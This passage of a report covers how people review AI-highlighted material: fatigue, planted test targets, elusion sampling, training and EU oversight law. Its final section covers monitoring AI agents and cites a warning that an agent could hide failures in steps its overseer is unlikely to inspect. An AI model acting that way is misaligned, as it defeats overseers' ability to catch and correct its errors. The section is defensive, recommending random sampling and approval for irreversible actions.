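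The two hospitals' results differ on what happens without AI, but at both, detection with boxes alone fell by about ten points. Unlike a highlight, the speed monitor affects how thoroughly the doctor inspects the whole intestine. Late in the day, a reviewer may benefit more from help covering the material than from more highlights. Counting the polyps that the AI left unboxed and the doctor missed would be the best test of that idea, but neither hospital did so.

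### What to do first, and for how long

Across these experiments, tired people were more likely to neglect things that nothing drew their attention to, such as the red light and the unhighlighted aircraft, but they did not simply accept whatever the AI suggested. A schedule should therefore give first priority to having rested reviewers search the unhighlighted material.

Reviewers naturally judge the 30 highlights in the first hour and start on the other 370 pages when they are already less fresh. A team could instead have them begin each session with unhighlighted pages and save some highlights for the end, when an obvious place to look may help them keep going. This is an inference, as none of these studies compared the two orders in tired reviewers. Starting with unhighlighted pages also makes little sense when a single decisive passage would end the search, because the AI has probably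 highlighted it already.

The studies differ on how long a session should be. Wohleber et al. note that in standard laboratory tasks most of the decline comes in the first 20 to 30 minutes, while their own students lasted about 45. The breast-screening readers studied by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) maintained their performance over as many as 200 women's scans, or about 100 minutes of reading, but they were experts working without highlights. DroneLife, a trade publication, reports that a 2025 dissertation by Snowil Lopes at Clemson University found substantial fatigue even in fairly short shifts of AI-assisted drone inspection.

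A team without data of its own could start with sessions of about 45 minutes for monotonous material and then adjust. A paired pilot can supply that data if the organisers record when each reviewer reached each known target during a session. If reviewers find as many of the AI's misses in the last 15 minutes as in the first 15, the sessions are not too long. The students' late recovery suggests that people work better when they know a session will end soon, so a fixed finishing time may help more than an open-ended session.

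### Breaks

None of these studies compared highlighted review with and without scheduled breaks, so the case for breaks is also an inference. The screening readers took breaks when they chose, which may be one reason their performance held up so well. A team can still work out whether breaks would be worth the time.

In the 13-hour review of the 400-page file, a ten-minute break after every 45 minutes means 17 breaks, or almost three hours. At $60 an hour, that costs about $170. If one page in 100 contains a target, the file holds four. If the breaks raise the share that reviewers find by five percentage points, reviewers find 0.2 more targets on average, at a cost of about $850 for each additional one. Breaks would be well worth it for an email that could decide a lawsuit, even if the true gain were much smaller than five points, but not for a target worth only $200. In practice the cost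 would be lower, because a 13-hour review already includes breaks for meals and at least one night.

### Batch size and the order of cases

Researchers have rigorously tested the order in which cases are read. In English breast screening, two readers judge each woman's mammograms, usually in batches. If both read a batch in the same order and tire towards the end, they both perform worst on the same women's mammograms. If one reads the batch in reverse order, at least one reader should be fresh for each woman.

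Taylor-Phillips and colleagues tested this in the CO-OPS trial (published in 2016). They randomised batches of mammograms from almost 1.2 million women at 46 screening centres to be read by two readers in either the same order or opposite orders. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The trial was large enough to rule out an increase in detected cancers of more than about one in 20.

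Changing the order probably didn't help because readers got little or no worse during a batch. A batch of 30 to 50 women takes only 15 to 25 minutes at the usual pace, and the later analysis found no loss of sensitivity over much longer runs. The result is good evidence against spending money on reordering short batches for expert readers. It is much weaker evidence about two lawyers who each spend 13 hours on the same file, where a decline towards the end is more likely. They could start at opposite ends at almost no cost, provided the documents make sense in either order.

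Teams should be more careful about sorting cases by the AI's score. Putting the most suspicious cases first lets reviewers see them while fresh, but it leaves a long final stretch with hardly any targets. Reviewers would reach that stretch when they were most tired, and the low-prevalence effect would make them miss even more. Mixing the low-scoring cases in with the others avoids this. No study here tested either order with highlights, so a team that wants to sort by score should first compare the two in a pilot.

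### Night work and short sleep

The evidence for moving careful searches out of the night is stronger, although most of it comes from tasks other than review. Clegg and colleagues cite their own meta-analysis, in which sleep deprivation harmed performance about three times as much during the body's night as during its day. A reviewer who has missed a night's sleep would therefore probably work better at two in the afternoon than at four in the morning. Sleep deprivation also harmed performance less on complex tasks than on simple monitoring, which suggests that the ability to judge a difficult highlight may hold up better than the ability to scan many pages for something rare.

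Sleeping first would be better still. According to Kayser and colleagues, one night's sleep can restore performance after total sleep deprivation, but people need several nights to recover from a run of short ones. A manager should not expect one night off to restore a team that has slept five hours a night for a week.

Splitting the day between reviewers may also help. *The Role of an Artificial Intelligence Method of Improving the Diagnosis* notes that some hospitals found better results in afternoon colonoscopies than in morning ones. It links this to doctors' daily rhythms and to whether they had worked all day or only the afternoon, citing a 2018 meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues. A reviewer who takes over at lunchtime may therefore do better than one who has worked since morning, though nobody has tested this for finding what an AI misses.

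Managers should base these decisions on a rule about hours awake and time of day, which is safer than relying on how tired people feel. People who sleep too little for many nights stop noticing how much worse they are doing, and the naval personnel became more confident in their false alarms as the night went on. For the same reason, a rested reviewer should recheck what a colleague found at four in the morning, including anything the colleague was sure about.

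When a team has to work through the night, a tired reviewer could judge the highlights, since the Berlin students and the naval personnel both handled an aid's suggestions about as carefully at night as by day, or more so. A rested colleague could then search the unhighlighted material in the morning. The file should stay open until that search is finished, and anyone who needs an answer overnight should know that a person has reviewed only the highlighted part so far.

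## Checking that unhighlighted material is still being reviewed

A manager can schedule rested people to search the unhighlighted pages without knowing whether they do it. A reviewer who judged all 30 highlights but skimmed the other 370 pages hands in much the same report as one who read everything. To tell them apart, an organisation has to test how well reviewers search those pages, using its paired pilot results as a baseline.

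### Planted targets

The most direct test is to plant known targets in live work and count how many the reviewers find. The best targets to plant are real ones that the AI missed in the past. The organisers should run the AI after planting them and count only those it leaves unhighlighted. They could instead hide the highlight on a target the AI detected, but such targets are probably easier for people to find too, so the test would overstate how well reviewers search unhighlighted material.

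Suppose reviewers find 12 of 20 planted items, or 60%. The 95% interval is roughly 36% to 81%, which includes both of the median rates at which Taib's readers found what the AI missed, 71% unaided and 39% with highlights. If a team's own pilot had put unaided detection at 71%, finding nine or fewer of 20 would be a reason to worry. So would finding 60 of 100, because the interval would then be 50% to 70%, which excludes 71%.

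Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the system immediately reveals that it was fake. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these insertions, seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

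They found that an individual's score is unreliable until it is based on many plants. A screener had to see an average of 125 plants before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching 80%, the minimum they recommend when a low score has consequences for someone, took 214. A lawyer who reads 240 pages a day, with one plant in every 100 pages, would need more than ten weeks to see 125. Most organisations should therefore use plants to judge the whole team.

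*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that missed plants could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a reviewer who finds 71% of plants will miss at least one in a set of five about 82% of the time. A single miss is therefore weak evidence of a problem, and a rule that acts on every miss would mostly respond to chance.

The airport scores reflect real ability, since screeners who scored better on the fake images also did better when auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught the real items in 79% of 1,184 tests, a lower rate than for the fake images, so the scores are more useful for comparing people or months than for estimating how many real threats get through. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the study didn't test how highlights affect the search.

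Reviewers can learn to recognise planted test items. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images containing planted threats. The screeners judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. Similarly, a reviewer could recognise a planted email by an odd date format or a sender who appears nowhere else in the file.

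At the airport in Buser's study, average scores rose over the four years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. They advise replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%. A reviewer may also relax after finding a plant and assume the rest of the item is clear. To prevent this, the airport made screeners inspect the bag again without the fake image.

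Planted test items also change how people search. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a rare letter T and found more of the real ones when the experimenters added extra Ts with feedback. In further experiments, the benefit depended on how closely the plants resembled the real targets. Eye tracking showed that people were drawn to things that looked like the plants but did not inspect more items. If every plant is an email about brakes, reviewers could score well on the plants and still overlook a memo about steering. Plants should vary as much as the real targets do, and someone must keep a list of them so that none ends up as evidence in court.

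### Searching a random sample again

Planted targets can only test for things the organisers thought of. To find other things that reviewers missed, a colleague can search a random sample of the unhighlighted items they marked as clear. The colleague should not see the highlights or the reviewers' answers.

Lawyers use a similar check, called an elusion test, to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. *There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, defines it as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to hand over or review. The law firm Sidley describes a broader version from a patent dispute over neck-worn fans, in which the sample also had to include documents that people had read and judged irrelevant. Highlighted review needs this broader version because it tests the readers as well as the search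 terms.

Even if a sample contains no targets, the rest of the material may contain many. If *p* is the share of items that contain a target, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* items is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The true rate could therefore still be as high as about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. With no targets in a sample of 300 items, the rate could be up to about 1%, so 10,000 items could still contain about 100 targets.

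Whether 100 missed documents is a lot depends on how many relevant ones the review found. If it found 900, it found at least 90% of the total, but if it found 50, it may have missed two-thirds. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends also sampling the documents that reviewers marked as relevant. Some of those may be irrelevant, which would inflate the number counted as found.

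The colleague will miss some targets too. If they recognise only 71% of the targets they see, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with as many as about 140 remaining targets, rather than 100. Adding known targets to the sample helps measure how often the colleague misses them.

Reviewers may miss few targets only because the AI left few for them to find, so the team should compare the number they found in the unhighlighted material with the number they missed. Suppose they found 12 unhighlighted targets, and a colleague then finds two more in a random sample of 1,000 from the 10,000 unhighlighted items they passed. That suggests they missed about 20, so they found 12 out of about 32, or 38%.

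This estimate is very rough. Finding two targets in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with anything from 2 to 72 remaining targets, so the reviewers' share could be between 14% and 83%. Combining samples from several months would narrow the range if the AI and the material stay much the same. For exact calculations, The Future Society & IEEE's *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023) includes equations, worked examples and a chapter on sample size.

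### What behavioural records can show

Review software can record what people do at little cost, but the records are easy to misread.

| Record | Result that should worry a manager | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per item | Too little time for anyone to have read the item | A long time may be a phone call |
| Share of pages or frames opened | Whole files or long stretches unopened | People can open a page without reading it |
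| Gaze coverage | Large areas that nobody looked at | People can look at a target and not recognise it |
| Targets that reviewers add | Far fewer than the AI's known miss rate implies | The numbers are small, and a better AI leaves fewer to add |

These records can prove that someone did not review a page, but not that they did. If a reviewer spends 40 minutes on 370 unhighlighted pages, that is six and a half seconds a page, and no one reads that fast. If the same reviewer spends six hours on them, or about one minute a page instead of two, the records can't show whether that was good judgement or neglect.

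Time spent on a task can be a weak sign of careful review. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each to do with an AI that writes code. In two of the tasks, the AI's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they fixed such a defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Some of the extra time may have gone into fixing the defect rather than finding it.

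The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish success from failure. People who fixed the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Software that treats a still keyboard as idleness would have rated the better reviewers lower. Gaze was not a reliable indicator either. Across all participants, people's eyes came to rest less often per minute when they fixed the defect, but among those who fixed one defect and missed another, they came to rest more often for the one they fixed.

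Records of what people opened don't show whether they took it into account, as already seen in the space-capsule simulation. In another experiment with that simulation, reported by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey in *Misuse of automation*, five of the 11 students who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the information that contradicted it.

The number of targets reviewers add is closer to what a manager wants to know. If the AI misses about ten targets a month and reviewers normally find 71% of them, they should add about seven. A single month with only four is weak evidence of a problem, because chance alone would produce four or fewer about one month in six. Several such months in a row would justify planting more targets.

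Asking reviewers how confident they are helps even less. Dissanayake's participants left 43 of 71 hidden defects unfixed, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with each person's usual rating, so a reviewer's report of being less thorough than usual is worth taking seriously.

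Mitchell and colleagues recommend tracking review times and how often people disagree with the AI, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behavior to score well on these measures. For example, reviewers who know their time is tracked can leave pages open while they do something else. Monitoring also has some benefit of its own. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites an experiment in which filming people improved their overall detection but did not reduce the low-prevalence effect.

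### Training people with AI misses

If these checks show that reviewers neglect the unhighlighted material, letting them experience the AI's misses has better support as a remedy than warning them about the danger. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. The students ran the space-capsule simulation with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. The researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also failed to announce two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter told them afterwards which faults they had overlooked.

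In the main session, the aid missed a fault for the first time after nine correct announcements. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% overlooked the fault until the situation was critical, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. The trained students had also been opening more readings when the aid was not announcing a fault, about 19 a minute compared with 14. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the groups did about equally well, so the students who had only been warned seem to have learned the same lesson from the first miss.

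The training did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. When the aid misdiagnosed a fault at the end, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, as described by Bahner and colleagues, wrong diagnoses during training made people check later diagnoses more carefully but did not make them check more while the aid was silent. To prepare people for AI misses, trainers should therefore use files in which the AI left important passages unmarked, and afterwards show the trainees what they overlooked. Practice at rejecting false highlights probably won't help them search unhighlighted material.

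*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, is more pessimistic and concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two results are compatible if training reduces the bias without removing it, and 18% of the trained students did still overlook the unannounced fault.

It is unclear how long the benefit lasts. In Reichenbach's experiment, students who saw the aid fail at the start checked its diagnoses more thoroughly for the whole session, which lasted up to two hours. In Dissanayake's, people fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task without any defect came in between. Only six people had that intervening task, so this is weak evidence that the effect fades quickly. Occasionally planting errors and giving reviewers feedback on them would be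 an easy way to renew it.

Explaining automation bias to people is easier than staging failures, but it seems to help them reject wrong instructions without helping them notice what an aid misses. In another experiment in her report to NASA, Skitka taught some students about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. They followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with ordinary training, but overlooked just as many events that the aid didn't announce. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions, or adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, reduced neither kind of error.

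### Accountability and second reviewers

Making people accountable for the result has had disappointing effects in experiments. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights with unreliable automation. Telling some of them that they would be held accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that an organisation can create the feeling.

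None of these experiments put anyone's job or licence at risk. An organisation can still name a person responsible for searching the unhighlighted material, since otherwise everyone may assume someone else has done it. Mitchell and colleagues add that reviewers should not benefit from approving the AI's work, and that managers should drop output targets that discourage careful checking. For example, a law firm that pays reviewers by the file rewards speed even if it asks them to read thoroughly.

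Skitka found no benefit from adding a second reviewer. She compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs did not overlook reliably fewer of the unannounced events. The second member of each pair, the co-pilot, also had a stack of multiplication problems to work through, which may have been a distraction, and both members could see the same aid.

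Independence between reviewers probably matters more than the number of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer finds 39% of the targets the AI missed when working with highlights and 71% without. If their errors were unrelated, two reviewers with highlights would together overlook 37% of those targets, while a pair in which only one sees the highlights would overlook 18%. Real pairs will do worse, because some targets are hard for everyone. Having two people search for rare targets also weakened the low-prevalence effect in one laboratory experiment but not in another.

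A full second search doubles the labour cost. A team that can't afford it could give a second reviewer only the unhighlighted parts of the most important files, without telling them what the first reviewer found.

### Re-testing the AI

Reviewers can search as carefully as ever and still miss more targets if the AI gets worse. This is one reason to run the regular local tests that Clauser recommends in her 2026 editorial in *Radiology*, and to repeat them after a change of software or mammography machine.

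The overall score is not enough to judge an update, because the AI can improve overall and still miss targets it used to highlight. Suppose it highlights 180 of 200 known targets before an update and 182 afterwards. It may have gained 12 targets and lost 10. Reviewers who have learned where the old version was weak will not know to look for those 10, so someone should examine them and tell the reviewers what they have in common.

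The results can also help developers. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 study in which AI raised the accuracy of 40 clinicians reading knee scans from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes to automation bias. They then studied the AI's errors and adjusted the model to make it less likely to mislead.

### What EU law requires

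The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong and override it. The design must also enable them to stay aware of the risk of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as some police and recruitment systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as many medical devices. They probably would not cover a law firm searching a client's files.

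Awareness is a modest requirement. Skitka's students who had learned about automation bias missed as many unannounced events as the others. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how much unhighlighted material people must search. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in camera footage, it does require two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. This protects against false matches, but not against the AI failing to recognise a suspect. An organisation will have to do more than the Act explicitly requires to find out whether its oversight works.

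### Reviewing the work of AI agents

An AI agent working by itself may leave a record of thousands of actions. The person overseeing it typically reads a summary, the test results and any steps that another program has flagged. Everything else in the record is unhighlighted material.

Dissanayake's participants had much less to check, because each task involved a single piece of code, but they still left 61% of the hidden defects unfixed. The researchers had told them that the automatic checks covered only basic functions. Even so, a passed check had much the same effect as a missing highlight. One participant said of two of these checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct."

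In 65 of the 71 cases, people checked the code more than the task required, but often in the wrong way. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the mistake, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not. In 35 cases people ran a test that could reveal the defect, and in five of those they did not realise what the result meant. Most of these reviews would have looked diligent in an activity log.

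The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. This improvement is what we would expect if feedback on missed defects helps, though practice could explain some of it.

Neither of these 2026 papers tested a remedy. Mitchell and colleagues propose many, some of which have support from other kinds of work. The airport data support planting errors, and asking people to record their own judgement before they see the AI's resembles Kunar's experiments with mammograms. Mitchell and colleagues' new suggestions remain untested, including tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise and checking whether an agent's reports become easier to skim as its overseer tires.

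They also warn that an agent could confine its failures to steps it predicts its overseer won't inspect. Random sampling is a good defence, because the agent can't know which steps a person will read. The sample should come from the raw record of actions, since the agent's summary may leave out failures.

Sampling works for problems that recur, but not for a single disastrous action. If a program flags 40 of an agent's 4,000 steps and a person reads a random 300 of the rest, the person has about an 8% chance of seeing a particular harmful step that the program didn't flag. For actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, it is safer to make the agent wait for a person's approval, provided that such requests are rare.
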